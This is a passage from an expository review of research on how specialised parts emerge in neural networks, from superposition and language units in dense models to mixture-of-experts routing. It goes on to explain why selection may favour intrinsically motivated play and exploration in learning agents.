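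Sharing therefore works better when features rarely occur together. Suppose each colour is present independently with probability q, and the network's error is the sum of the squared differences between the true and recovered values. Sharing gives an average error of 1.5q² + 1.5q³. If the network instead gives two colours a neuron each and always guesses the average for the third, its average error is q − q². Sharing is better when q is below one-third. At q = 0.1, the errors are about 0.017 with sharing and 0.09 without it, while at q = 0.5 they are about 0.56 and 0.25.

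Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. Given five features and two neurons, a network represented only the two most important features when all of them were usually present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon. The designers provided the features and the small number of neurons but did not reward sharing neurons between features, so this sharing, called superposition, emerged without being designed in. This is a stronger form of emergence than specialisation between groups that designers have already defined.

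Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) found in *Emergent phases of superposition* that very narrow networks fail to represent some features at all, even when all features are equally common. These networks still represent more features than they have neurons. The width needed to represent every feature grows roughly in proportion to E ln(n/E), where n is the total number of features and E is the average number present at once.

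### Shared neurons with separable functions

Functions may be separable even if they share neurons. Suppose one neuron's activity is a + b and another's is a − b, where a and b are signals for two different functions. Switching off either neuron would disrupt both functions. But the sum of the two activities depends only on a, and the difference only on b, so an experimenter could remove one signal and leave the other intact by manipulating the sum or the difference.

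Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for such combinations in recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. They compared the task of responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus with the task of choosing the stronger of two stimuli. In networks with tanh neurons, a common type, assigning individual neurons to the tasks gave a double-dissociation score of 0.00. The score rose to 0.37 with rotations, which combine neurons much as in the example above, and to 0.47 with more general linear combinations. Networks with softplus neurons scored 0.59 even when the researchers assigned individual neurons. In these networks, the type of neuron, a design choice unrelated to scarcity, determined whether individual neurons specialised.

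This weakens the argument from superposition, because tests on single neurons can miss functions that are separate in this broader sense. But the problem remains when there are more features than neurons. Two neurons can't provide three independent directions, so no rotation would let an experimenter remove red from the three-colour network without affecting green or blue.

### Which kinds of scarcity favour separate parts

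Béna and Goodman found that small groups of neurons specialise, while Elhage and colleagues found that small networks share neurons among features. These results are compatible because a shortage of neurons can favour separate groups for jobs that must be done at the same time, and shared neurons for features that rarely occur together. In Béna and Goodman's task, both digits are present on every trial, so a group that represented both with too few neurons would face constant interference. Features in superposition are usually absent, so they seldom interfere. The ten possible values of a single digit never occur together, so a half of the network specialised in one digit could still share its neurons among all ten values.

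A penalty on connections favours separation more consistently, provided that it removes connections instead of just weakening them. Clune and colleagues showed this for evolved networks, and Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, found a similar effect with gradient descent. They trained a network on five calculations, including a + b and ab, without dividing its neurons into groups. They then scored how far each layer's most important connections served just one calculation. In the deepest hidden layer, the median score was 0.28 without the penalty and 0.88 with it, while the first layer remained largely shared. When they kept only the connections that mattered most for one calculation, the network could still do that calculation but did worse on the others.

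This penalty depended on the absolute strength of each connection. A penalty on squared strength had much less effect, probably because it favours many weak connections over a few strong ones, as in Kashtan and colleagues' model. The specialised connections emerged without being built in, but each calculation had its own outputs, which may partly explain why specialisation was strongest near the outputs.

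Penalising neural activity can favour either separate or mixed neurons. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) shows that the result depends on which combinations of inputs occur. Suppose two uncorrelated signals each vary between −1 and 1, and neurons can't have negative activity. A neuron carrying one signal needs a baseline activity of 1. A mixed neuron carrying their sum needs a baseline of 2 if both signals can be −1 at once. If energy use rises with the square of activity, the mixed neuron's baseline uses 4 units of energy, while the baselines of two separate neurons use 2 in total. But if the sum never falls below −1, the mixed neuron needs a baseline of only 1 and uses less energy than the pair.

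Brains use energy for both connections and activity, so they are under some pressure to separate functions, though they may also share neurons among features that rarely occur together. A standard language model has a fixed number of neurons and a vast number of rarely used features to represent. Its training usually includes weight decay, which weakens connections without removing them, but no penalty on activity. These conditions favour heavy sharing of neurons, unless designers divide the model into parts or change what training penalises.

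## Specialised parts inside current large models

A dense language model uses all its parameters on every token. Its designers build only a stack of similar layers, so any specialised parts develop without being designed in. In a mixture of experts, the designers instead divide layers into separate networks and add a rule for sharing work among them.

### Language units in dense models

Neuroscientists locate a person's language network with a functional localiser. They record brain activity while the person reads sentences and strings of made-up words, then pick out the areas that respond more to the sentences. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) did the same with language models. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, all twelve words long, and recorded the activity of the units in every layer's output. A model with 32 layers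 and 4,096 units per layer has 131,072 such units. The researchers treated the units that most reliably responded more to sentences, typically the top 1%, as the model's language units.

Removing these units badly damaged the models' language. Without them, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but after losing the same number of random units, it still wrote that the fox jumps over the lazy dog. Across ten models, removing only 0.125% of units noticeably lowered scores on language tests, while removing random units made little difference.

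The units also responded less to equations and computer code than to sentences, as the human language network does. However, the experiment couldn't show a double dissociation, because a model without its language units can't interpret any written question, including one about arithmetic. People with damage confined to the language areas can often still do arithmetic.

The results for other abilities were mixed. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for reasoning units by comparing hard and easy arithmetic, and for social inference units by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about out-of-date photographs. Removing the units had the expected effect in only three of ten models for reasoning and four of ten for social inference.

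Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested 16 models with up to 90 billion parameters. Removing the most responsive 1% of units did not lower scores significantly more than removing random units. On one mathematics test, removing the least responsive units lowered scores the most. Removing the arithmetic units lowered scores on social tests more than removing the social units did.

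### Finding neurons by their effects

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, instead selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. They used 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of similar problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They scored each neuron as

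(activity on one problem − activity on the other) × (sensitivity of the answer to that neuron).

A neuron scores highly only if its activity differs between the two problems and that difference affects the answer. The researchers took the top 0.1% of neurons for each task in six dense models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They then replaced the activity of one task's neurons with the activity those same neurons had on the alternative problem, and measured the effect on the other tasks.

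| Neurons disrupted | Fall in accuracy on tasks of the same kind | Fall in accuracy on other kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is good evidence that functional specialisation can arise without being built in, but the separation is only partial. The top neurons for two tasks of the same kind overlapped by 12.9% on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks of different kinds. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.1% at most. Tasks of different kinds therefore share far more top neurons than chance would predict, and even tasks of the same kind rely mostly on different ones.

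Han and colleagues argue that this specialisation can't have arisen to save energy, because training didn't penalise active neurons. They suggest that it prevents interference. A detective story may require a model to follow the grammar, motives and physical evidence at once, and learning about one could overwrite what it knows about another.

This argument rules out an energy penalty as a necessary condition for specialisation, but it doesn't rule out scarcity in general. Interference is worse when neurons are scarce, as in Béna and Goodman's digit task. Training models of different widths on the same text would test whether a shortage of neurons matters. Han and colleagues examined one much smaller model, GPT-2, and found only a division between language and everything else. But GPT-2 couldn't do the reasoning tasks, so it can't show how a small but competent model would divide those tasks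 among its parts.

Researchers can also look for specialised groups of neurons without choosing the tasks first. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) found thousands of small groups in Llama-3.1-8B for tasks such as grammatical agreement, copying and arithmetic. On only 10.3% of new prompts was a group of at most 128 neurons both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour within at least one layer.

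There is less evidence of separate wiring. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) treats GPT-2's 144 attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens, as a network. The 133 heads in its main connected part have 717 links and form five clusters, with a modularity score (Q) of 0.283. By a standard approximation, a random network with the same number of nodes and links would also score about 0.28. The clusters may still reflect real structure, because repeated searches found similar ones and always grouped together the five induction heads, which help the model continue repeated patterns.

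### How a mixture of experts works

In a mixture of experts, many smaller networks replace the single feed-forward network found in each layer of a dense model. Each token then goes through four steps:

1. The token reaches the layer as a list of numbers, called its hidden state.
2. The router multiplies this list by a matrix to give each expert a score, then usually converts the scores into probabilities.
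3. The few experts with the highest scores process the token. In Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, these are 8 of 128.
4. The layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the router's scores.

Training adjusts the router and the experts together, so a few experts with a small early lead can take over, much as one mode did in Kassenaar and colleagues' model. The rarely used experts take up memory but contribute little. The uneven load also wastes hardware, because companies usually spread the experts over many chips, and the whole layer waits for the busiest one.

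Designers therefore usually add a load-balancing penalty. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, give the standard form as

N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N),

where N is the number of experts, f is the share of tokens that an expert receives, and P is the average probability that the router gives it. If each token goes to one expert, the penalty is 1 when all experts are used equally and N when one expert gets everything. Without a balancing penalty, the busiest expert in DeepSeek-V2-Lite exceeded an even share by 6.14 times that share, according to *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (2025). With the penalty, the excess was 2.48 times.

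### How balancing can suppress topics

Suppose a layer has four experts, and for each token the router gives one expert a probability of 1. Half the training text is code and half is fiction, and each small batch contains only code or only fiction. The experts could specialise by topic, or by four equally common kinds of word.

| Arrangement | Shares in a code batch | Shares in a fiction batch | Penalty within each batch | Penalty over all batches |
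|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts for code, two for fiction | ½, ½, 0, 0 | 0, 0, ½, ½ | 2 | 1 |
| One expert for each kind of word | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 1 | 1 |

Whether experts specialise by topic or by kind of word, they are used equally over all the text. But if training calculates the penalty for uneven use separately for each batch, it penalises specialisation by topic and not by kind of word. Specialisation by kind of word also suits hardware that processes one batch at a time. If experts specialised by topic and each had its own chip, a batch of code would leave two chips idle and give the others twice as much work. Processing code and fiction together would remove the resulting delay.

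In models with up to 43 billion parameters, Qiu and colleagues found that experts developed clear preferences for topics when they balanced the use of experts over a much larger and more varied batch, instead of within small batches, where code, mathematics and literature used much the same experts. Balancing over the larger batch also improved text prediction and raised benchmark scores by about two points.

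The larger batch helped because it was more varied. When the researchers calculated the penalty from a small random sample of the whole batch's tokens, the benefit was nearly as large. Training therefore did not reward specialisation by topic directly, but preventing it made the models worse. The researchers supplied the experts, so this counts as a division of labour between supplied parts.

Developers have since relaxed the load-balancing constraint. According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), Qwen3 balances load over the whole batch, while DeepSeek-V3 adjusts the router's scores directly instead of relying on a penalty. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compared two 16-billion-parameter models and found more specialisation in the one without the penalty. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) proves that perfect balance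 and strong specialisation are compatible in principle.

In an influential early result, the developers of Mixtral reported in 2024 that its experts showed little preference for subject matter and seemed to follow syntax more closely. Qiu and colleagues suggest that load balancing within small batches partly explains such findings. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, think that Mixtral's experts probably didn't specialise because the model was built from an existing dense model.

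### What experts specialise in

Newer studies disagree partly because they describe specialisation at different scales. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) used a language model to label hundreds of experts from the text on which each had the most effect. They conclude that experts typically do narrow jobs, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. *RouterInterp* (2026) finds that one expert can cover many unrelated narrow subjects. If those subjects are spread evenly over broad topics, the expert will seem not to specialise in any topic.

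Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, studied neurons inside the experts of six open models. They scored each neuron by its activity, the strength of its output connections and the weight the router gave its expert. The top 6.25% of neurons overlapped by 58–74% between two samples of text from the same domain, but by only 15–24% between samples from different domains. Neurons chosen at random would overlap by about 6%.

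Most experts contained neurons for several domains, but 13–23% of experts held 66–83% of the neurons that appeared in only one domain's top set. The router tended to send those experts more text from the corresponding domain. A model can therefore have clear specialisation by subject without having a separate "mathematics expert". Format also matters, since the top neurons for multiple-choice and free-response versions of similar material overlapped by only 35%.

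Zhou and colleagues also followed this organisation through training. The ranking of neurons kept changing during pre-training, even when the ranking of whole experts looked stable. The neuron ranking barely changed during post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. This suggests that most of the specialisation comes from learning to predict text rather than from post-training, which often includes rewards.

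Experts also specialise by language, mostly near the beginning and end of the network. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) and *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) both report that languages share experts in the middle layers. The amount of specialisation depends on the model. In *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), 56.2% of a Qwen model's experts preferred either Hebrew or English, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model.

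Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offer a simple explanation for such patterns. Because the router only multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, tokens with similar hidden states must go to similar experts. The specialisation therefore reflects distinctions that the rest of the model has already made, and these may not match human categories. For example, when a model processed solutions to the same mathematics problem written by two different AI models, its most-used experts overlapped by only about 60%. The overlap was about the same for solutions to different problems written by the same AI model.

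Separate experts may also reduce how often unrelated features share neurons. Herbst and colleagues found that single neurons in experts identified concepts more accurately than single neurons in dense models, especially when the router used a small fraction of the experts. However, they tested each expert only on the tokens the router sent it, which may have made the concepts easier to tell apart.

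### Making topic groups usable on their own

A group of experts that prefers a topic can't necessarily handle that topic alone. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained two models with 128 experts per layer, eight of them active for each token. In the standard model, the experts grouped tokens by categories such as prepositions and definite articles. In the other model, the router chose a pool of experts for each document, and every token in the document had to use experts from that pool. These experts grouped tokens by topics such as health, news and US politics.

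When the researchers kept only the quarter of experts most relevant to a subject, the standard model's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points and the other model's by about one. The model learned the topics itself, without labels. But the shared pool made tokens from the same document more likely to use the same experts, which comes close to rewarding specialisation by topic directly.

In this experiment, the topic groups were useful mainly for running part of the model in less memory. They didn't improve the complete model, which scored slightly higher than the standard model on one broad test of knowledge (42.8% vs. 42.4%) but lower on grade-school mathematics (12.0% vs. 13.9%).

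### Experts that serve almost every input

Some experts seem to be generalists. Designers sometimes build these in, as in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where two experts in each layer process every token. But in *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) also found generalists among the experts that the router chooses. The designers supplied these experts but didn't reward any of them for becoming generalists. In three models, a "standing committee" of two to five experts per layer received a large share of the router's weight in nearly every subject. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts received 70.5% of the weight.

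This probably overstates how much of the model's computation the committees perform. By default, the researchers recorded the router's choices only at the last token of each prompt, and their main test used multiple-choice questions. At that token, the model may be preparing to choose an answer, whatever the subject. Balancing applies across all tokens, so a few experts can dominate at the last token and still receive a modest share of the total.

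Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found a similar effect in the later layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. These layers used nearly the same experts to process a difficult exam question and a passage about Wimbledon, but the experts used for each diverged once the model began generating a response. The researchers suspect that the layers were preparing the standard opening of the response while processing the input.

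Removing the committee from a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite reduced accuracy from 39% to between 3% and 12% in the examples reported. The model clearly depends on these experts, but the researchers didn't remove other experts with a similar share of the weight for comparison. Other evidence suggests that a few experts have unusual roles. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) traces extremely large activations to a handful of experts, including one in each of three early layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. These activations persist through most of the network, but removing all of these experts eliminates them.

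### Connection costs on computer chips

Clune and colleagues' explanation of modularity requires a penalty on connections. In a standard layer, a chip multiplies whole blocks of numbers at once, so a connection with a strength of zero usually takes as much computation as any other. Training doesn't penalise the connection either. Their explanation therefore predicts no pressure towards separate wiring within a layer. This is consistent with Han and colleagues' finding that different kinds of reasoning use different neurons in the same layers, though that finding is about function, not wiring.

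Communication between chips takes time and energy. If these demands shaped models the way the demands of long nerve fibres shape brains, experts that often work together should end up on the same chip, and each document should use only a few chips. But the usual balancing penalty spreads work out, because an idle chip wastes expensive hardware, whereas an inactive brain region saves energy.

Saving communication can even suppress specialisation. Balancing expert use within small batches was common partly because it required less communication between chips. Qiu and colleagues' method shares only counts of how often each expert is used, which adds less than 3% to the running time in suitable set-ups. Here, limited communication influenced the experts through the engineers' choice of penalty.

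The idea that modules make later changes easier applies better to large models, because it doesn't depend on wiring using up resources. In a preliminary test, Wang, Bhagia and Min further trained 32 experts from their topic-based model, then put them back with the other 96. The full model improved, but still performed worse than the 32 experts had on their own.

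## Why selection would favour play and exploration for their own sake

Play uses time and energy that an animal could spend finding food. The usual explanation for why it evolved is that play and exploration teach an animal things that help it later. But a kitten chasing a piece of string can't foresee those benefits, so something else must make it want to play.

### Doing something for its own sake

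The term "intrinsic motivation" goes back to 1950, when the psychologist Harry Harlow used it to explain why rhesus monkeys worked for hours on mechanical puzzles that brought them no food or other reward.

Clark Hull's drive theory, one of the most influential theories of motivation, had trouble explaining play and exploration. According to Hull, a lack of something the body needs, such as food or water, creates a drive, and an animal repeats whatever reduces that drive. Food is therefore a primary reward. An animal can also learn to value secondary rewards because they predict primary ones, as when a dog learns to like the sound of a tin opener.

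Singh, Lewis and colleagues conclude in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that evolution made exploration a primary reward, rather than a secondary one that animals learn to like because it has led them to food. They review evidence that hungry rats, in some conditions, explore an unfamiliar place before they eat, and that rats will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Children explore so soon after birth that they have had little opportunity to learn that it brings other rewards. Secondary rewards also lose their appeal unless the primary reward keeps following them, whereas the chance to explore keeps its appeal without this pairing.

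In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis propose a continuum between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards, based on how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to reproduction. Sex contributes more directly than childhood play does, but both only make reproductive success more likely. Barto and colleagues reject the distinction between rewards from inside the agent and rewards from outside because the brain generates every reward signal, usually using information from both inside and outside the agent. The pleasure of food, for example, depends on hunger as well as on the food. One drawback of the continuum is that no experiment can show exactly where intrinsic motivation begins.

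### Searching for the best reward

If evolution can decide what an animal finds rewarding, which rewards should it choose? Singh and colleagues define the best reward function for a learning agent as

r* = argmax E[F(h)], taken over all r in R.

R is the set of reward functions the agent could have. The history h is everything that happens in the life of an agent that learns from reward function r, in an environment drawn at random from those it may face. The fitness function F scores the whole life, and E[F(h)] is the average score.

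The formula contains one search inside another. In the inner search, an agent looks for the policy that earns the most reward during its life. The outer search, which represents evolution, compares reward functions by the fitness agents achieve over their whole lives and keeps the best one. Singh and colleagues expect the two searches to find different things. For example, if food is always in closed boxes but the boxes are in different places for each agent, evolution can make opening boxes rewarding, while each agent has to learn where its own boxes are.

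The set R includes reward functions that reward the agent only for what raises its fitness. The best reward function in the set can't do worse than these on average, since the outer search could always choose one of them. This is true by definition, so we can't infer from it what the best reward function looks like. It could be fitness itself, or a reward for meeting some ordinary bodily need.

An earlier experiment gave exactly that result. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) tested 3,240 reward functions in a small world with food in one corner and water in another. An agent's fitness rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness directly, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst, and the best set this penalty at 0.04 per step. The penalty acted as a drive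 much like those Hull described and involved no curiosity. Some other reward functions kept agents from being thirsty far more of the time but produced lower fitness, because they rewarded not being thirsty too strongly.

### The Boxes experiment

Singh and colleagues then looked for something closer to play. Their agent lived on a 6 × 6 grid, divided by barriers into four rooms, with boxes in two of the four corners. The boxes stayed in the same corners throughout an agent's life, but those corners varied between agents. When the agent opened a box, it was half-open for one step and then fully open, at which point any food inside escaped. The agent therefore had to eat on the step right after opening the box. At each step, an open box closed with a probability of 0.1, and it then contained food again. Each meal raised fitness by one.

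The agent used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward for each action in each situation. Its reward could depend on whether it was hungry and on whether each box was closed, half-open or open, but not on its location. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions of this kind.

They did this under two conditions. In one, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and food was available throughout. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps, but the boxes were empty for the first 10,000. The table gives the best reward function for each condition.

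| Agent's situation | Food throughout life | Food only in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open and one closed | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open and one open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open and one closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open and one closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
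| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

When food was available throughout life, opening one box while the other was open earned a reward of 0.2, more than a quarter of the largest reward for eating. When food came late, opening a box earned no positive reward but reduced the penalty for hunger from 0.05 to 0.01, so it was rewarding only compared with doing anything else.

Because of that small difference, agents with this reward function ran back and forth opening empty boxes during the first half of their lives, and so learned the way between the boxes. When food appeared, they could start eating at once. The best fitness-based reward function gave −0.01 at every step until the food arrived, so until then its agents could not learn that boxes were worth opening.

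In both conditions, the best reward function produced more fitness than the best fitness-based one. Agents with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box for it to close, which takes ten steps on average. Agents with the best reward function moved between the boxes and ate more, because the walk to the other box is usually shorter than that wait. Some other reward functions made agents open boxes even more often, but left them too little time to eat.

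The reward for opening boxes emerged from the outer search, since the fitness function counted only meals. But the designers let reward depend on only a few things, including the state of the boxes, and used their experience with the task to choose which values to try. They also tested every combination of those values, so the experiment can't show whether evolution would reach the best one by small steps. The condition in which food appeared late is better evidence for play, because its agents opened empty boxes for 10,000 steps. When food is always available, opening a box comes just before eating, so a reward for opening it is hardly different from a reward for food.

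Agents with the fitness-based reward also explored, even though they were not rewarded for exploring. They started with value estimates close to zero for every action and received a small penalty whenever they were hungry. Any action they tried soon looked worse than the untried ones, so they kept trying new ones. Agents ate much less when hunger carried no penalty, probably because they lost this incentive to try new actions. Combining low reward with optimistic starting estimates is therefore a simple alternative to curiosity, though the effect fades as the agent learns.

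### A bird that keeps looking for worms

The second experiment gave the agent a reason to explore throughout its life. Singh and colleagues simulated a bird in three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. The bird couldn't see the worm until it got there. Once the bird had eaten the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird planned its moves with a model of the world learned from experience, but it did not remember which corridors it had already searched.

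Its reward was

r = a × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The second part is larger for actions that the bird has not taken recently. The search chose the weights a and b.

With the best weights (0.147 for eating and 0.989 for neglected actions), the bird ate about 409 worms on average in 10,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate about 61. A bird rewarded only for eating ate about one, because its model kept predicting food where it had found food before, and it usually got stuck. The search showed that the bird should value neglected actions and how strongly, but curiosity did not arise from the search alone, because the designers had supplied the measure of how recently the bird had acted.

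The bird has to keep searching for as long as it lives, so a temporary reward for exploring would not have been enough. Programmers often add shaping rewards, which speed up learning without changing which policy is best in the long run, but the influence of these rewards fades as the agent learns.

### Why an unlimited agent would not need curiosity

An agent can gain more fitness by pursuing something other than fitness. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, trace this advantage to the agent's limits. They let the bird see the worm but restricted how many steps ahead it could plan, and searched for the best reward function at each planning depth from zero to nine.

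Curiosity was most useful to birds that could plan an intermediate number of steps ahead. At a planning depth of zero, the bird moved at random whatever its reward. At depth eight or more, it could always plan a route to the worm, and a reward for eating was already the best possible. In between, a bird too far from the worm could find no plan that led to food, so a reward for eating gave it no reason to prefer one move to another. Adding a reward for neglected actions made it search systematically, which in some cases helped as much as being able to plan two steps further ahead.

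Sorg and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that an unlimited agent never gains from a reward that differs from its designer's goal. Such an agent would still explore whenever the information was worth the effort, but it would do so for the sake of fitness, as someone might search a house for lost keys without enjoying it. The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels make a similar point about people, which Singh and colleagues quote. They argue that a person who fully understood how the world works would do best by caring only about their number of descendants. Because nobody understands the world that well, selection favours people who value eating and sex.

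Sorg and colleagues found that the best reward also depends on which limit the agent has. They tested three variations on the bird's world. In the first, the worm was hidden again. In the second, the middle of the grid was a dark room with two places the bird could not tell apart. In the third, a fan blew the bird away from the worm, and the bird's model could not represent the link between the wind and the worm's position. The table gives worms eaten per 1,000 steps, averaged over runs of 200,000 steps.

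| World | Reward for eating alone | Best reward found | Benchmark agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 0.01 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Dark room | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Fan | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

In the hidden-worm task, the benchmark agent remembered where it had already looked. It ate about 55% more than the curious bird, so better memory worked better than curiosity. The experiment did not measure the resources this memory uses, so it does not show whether memory would still be better once they are counted.

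A bird rewarded only for eating kept entering and leaving the dark room on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. The best reward function strongly penalised places that the model predicted badly, so the bird took the long way round. It did the same in the world with the fan. Selection here favoured the opposite of many artificial forms of curiosity, which reward prediction errors. The best reward functions in both worlds also included a small bonus for rarely tried actions, which helped the bird to build its model and shrank with experience.

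An agent's limits can make it worth rewarding something other than fitness, and which reward helps depends on the limit. A reward for exploring helps an agent that can't remember or plan well enough to search efficiently, but an agent that can't correct its model may do better to avoid what it doesn't understand.

### When exploring is not worth the effort

Searching for information takes time and energy even when it is useful, and deciding whether to search takes effort too. Godara and Alemán (2024), in *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning*, study an agent that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown chances of success, like a gambler choosing between slot machines. Before each choice, the agent can think further ahead, but each extra step of thinking lowers its score. They prove that, under the best policy, the agent thinks further only if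 doing so will change its present choice.

In their model, the agent estimates an option's chance of success as

(successes + 1) / (tries + 2).

Suppose one machine has paid out on three of five tries and a second is untried. Their estimated chances of paying out are 0.57 and 0.50, so an agent that does not think ahead plays the first. With ten plays left, it can expect 5.71 wins if it stays with the first machine, or 6.07 if it tries the second once and then stays with whichever looks better. Exploring therefore adds about 0.36 expected wins. If working this out lowers the agent's score by more than that, it should play the familiar machine.

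A built-in liking for untried options would let the agent gain those 0.36 wins without the calculation. This is probably the most direct argument from scarce computation to intrinsic motivation, because the liking replaces a calculation that the agent lacks the computing power to do. The liking is also a crude rule, because it would lead the agent to try the new machine even with only two plays left, when doing so slightly lowers the expected number of wins.

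Such a rule has some theoretical support. Sorg and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng, who gave agents a bonus for each action and made the bonus shrink as the agents repeated that action. These agents caught up with the performance of an ideal learner in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

### Drives in evolving populations

The searches above compared every candidate or sampled them systematically, but other researchers have let drives evolve in populations of simulated animals. In David Ackley and Michael Littman's early model from 1991, evolution shaped both the rewards agents learned from and how they behaved. Singh and colleagues note that this model evolved secondary reward directly, whereas in their own framework evolution sets only the primary reward and each agent learns which situations lead to it.

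A decade later, in *Alife Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior*, Burtsev, Red'ko and Gusarev put 200 agents on a line of 900 cells where grass grew at random. Each agent could see only its own cell and the two beside it. At each step, it could rest, move, jump several cells, eat or mate. Moving used four times as much energy as resting, and jumping or mating used twenty times as much. An agent died when its energy ran out.

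A network with 63 connections controlled each agent, and offspring inherited a mixture of their parents' connection strengths with small mutations. The first generation already had instincts to eat nearby grass, to mate with neighbours and to jump away when crowded. Two of the network's inputs represented a motivation to find food, which rose as the agent's energy fell, and a motivation to mate, which rose with its energy. The connections from both inputs started at zero strength, so the motivations had no effect until evolution strengthened those connections.

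Burtsev and colleagues compared these agents with others whose motivation inputs they had switched off. When grass was very scarce, both populations died out. At an intermediate level, only the agents with motivations survived. When grass was plentiful, both survived, but the population with motivations was larger. Its agents had evolved to suppress mating when they were short of energy and to seek mates when they had plenty.

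The agents therefore evolved to use the motivations, but the designers had supplied them and decided what each would measure. Agents without the motivation inputs had no information about their own energy, so part of the advantage may simply come from being able to detect when energy was low. The motivations concerned food and mating, as in Hull's theory, and the agents never evolved a motivation to explore for its own sake.

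The population without motivations evolved a rule that the designers had not included: rest when nothing is in view. An animal with a taste for exploration would have gone to see what lay beyond. Selection can favour staying put when movement uses a lot of energy and food may grow nearby.

### Exploration from competing needs

Having several needs may also lead an agent to explore, even without any reward for exploring. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, using a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different area. The agent could see only the squares around it. It had an internal level for each resource, which started at 0.5, fell by 0.004 at every step and rose when the agent stood where that resource was present. Its task was to keep all four levels close to 5 over a single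 life of 30,000 steps.

One version of the agent had a single network. If d is the distance of a level from its target, this network's total need was

D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴),

and its reward at each step was the reduction in D. The other version had four smaller networks, one for each resource. Each of them received all the same information, but its reward depended only on its own level. To choose a move, the agent added up the values that the four networks gave to each direction and took the highest total. The two versions had the same number of parameters, about 1.09 million.

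Programmers usually make such agents explore by having them act at random for a while. Dulberg and colleagues started with entirely random moves and reduced the share of random moves to 1% over a period that they varied from 1 to 10,000 steps. The single-network agent did better when this period was longer, while the modular agent did about equally well regardless of its length. Even with almost no random moves, the modular agent matched or beat the single-network agent's best results.

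One proposal is that each network explores while another controls the agent. When the network for water is in control, the network for food receives input from places where its own control would not have taken the agent, and can learn from that input. The agent therefore never has to set time aside for exploring.

In another test, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20 halfway through the agent's life. The modular agent kept the other three levels steady, while the single-network agent lost control of them and did not clearly recover. Part of this result may come from the formula for D. With one level stuck 15 units from its target, moving another level the last unit to its target reduces D by only about 0.002. In the modular agent, the same change earns the network responsible for that level a reward of 1. The single network might have coped better if its reward had been the sum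 of the four separate rewards.

A later and fuller study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), tested modular agents in various environments and found that they remained effective as the number of needs increased. It describes their exploration as "intrinsic and emergent". The exploration was emergent in the sense that nothing in the reward encouraged it, but the designers supplied the separate networks, their rewards and the rule for combining them. Kidd had asked when selection might produce subagents with goals of their own. These experiments show what an agent can gain from having such subagents, but they don't show that selection would produce them.
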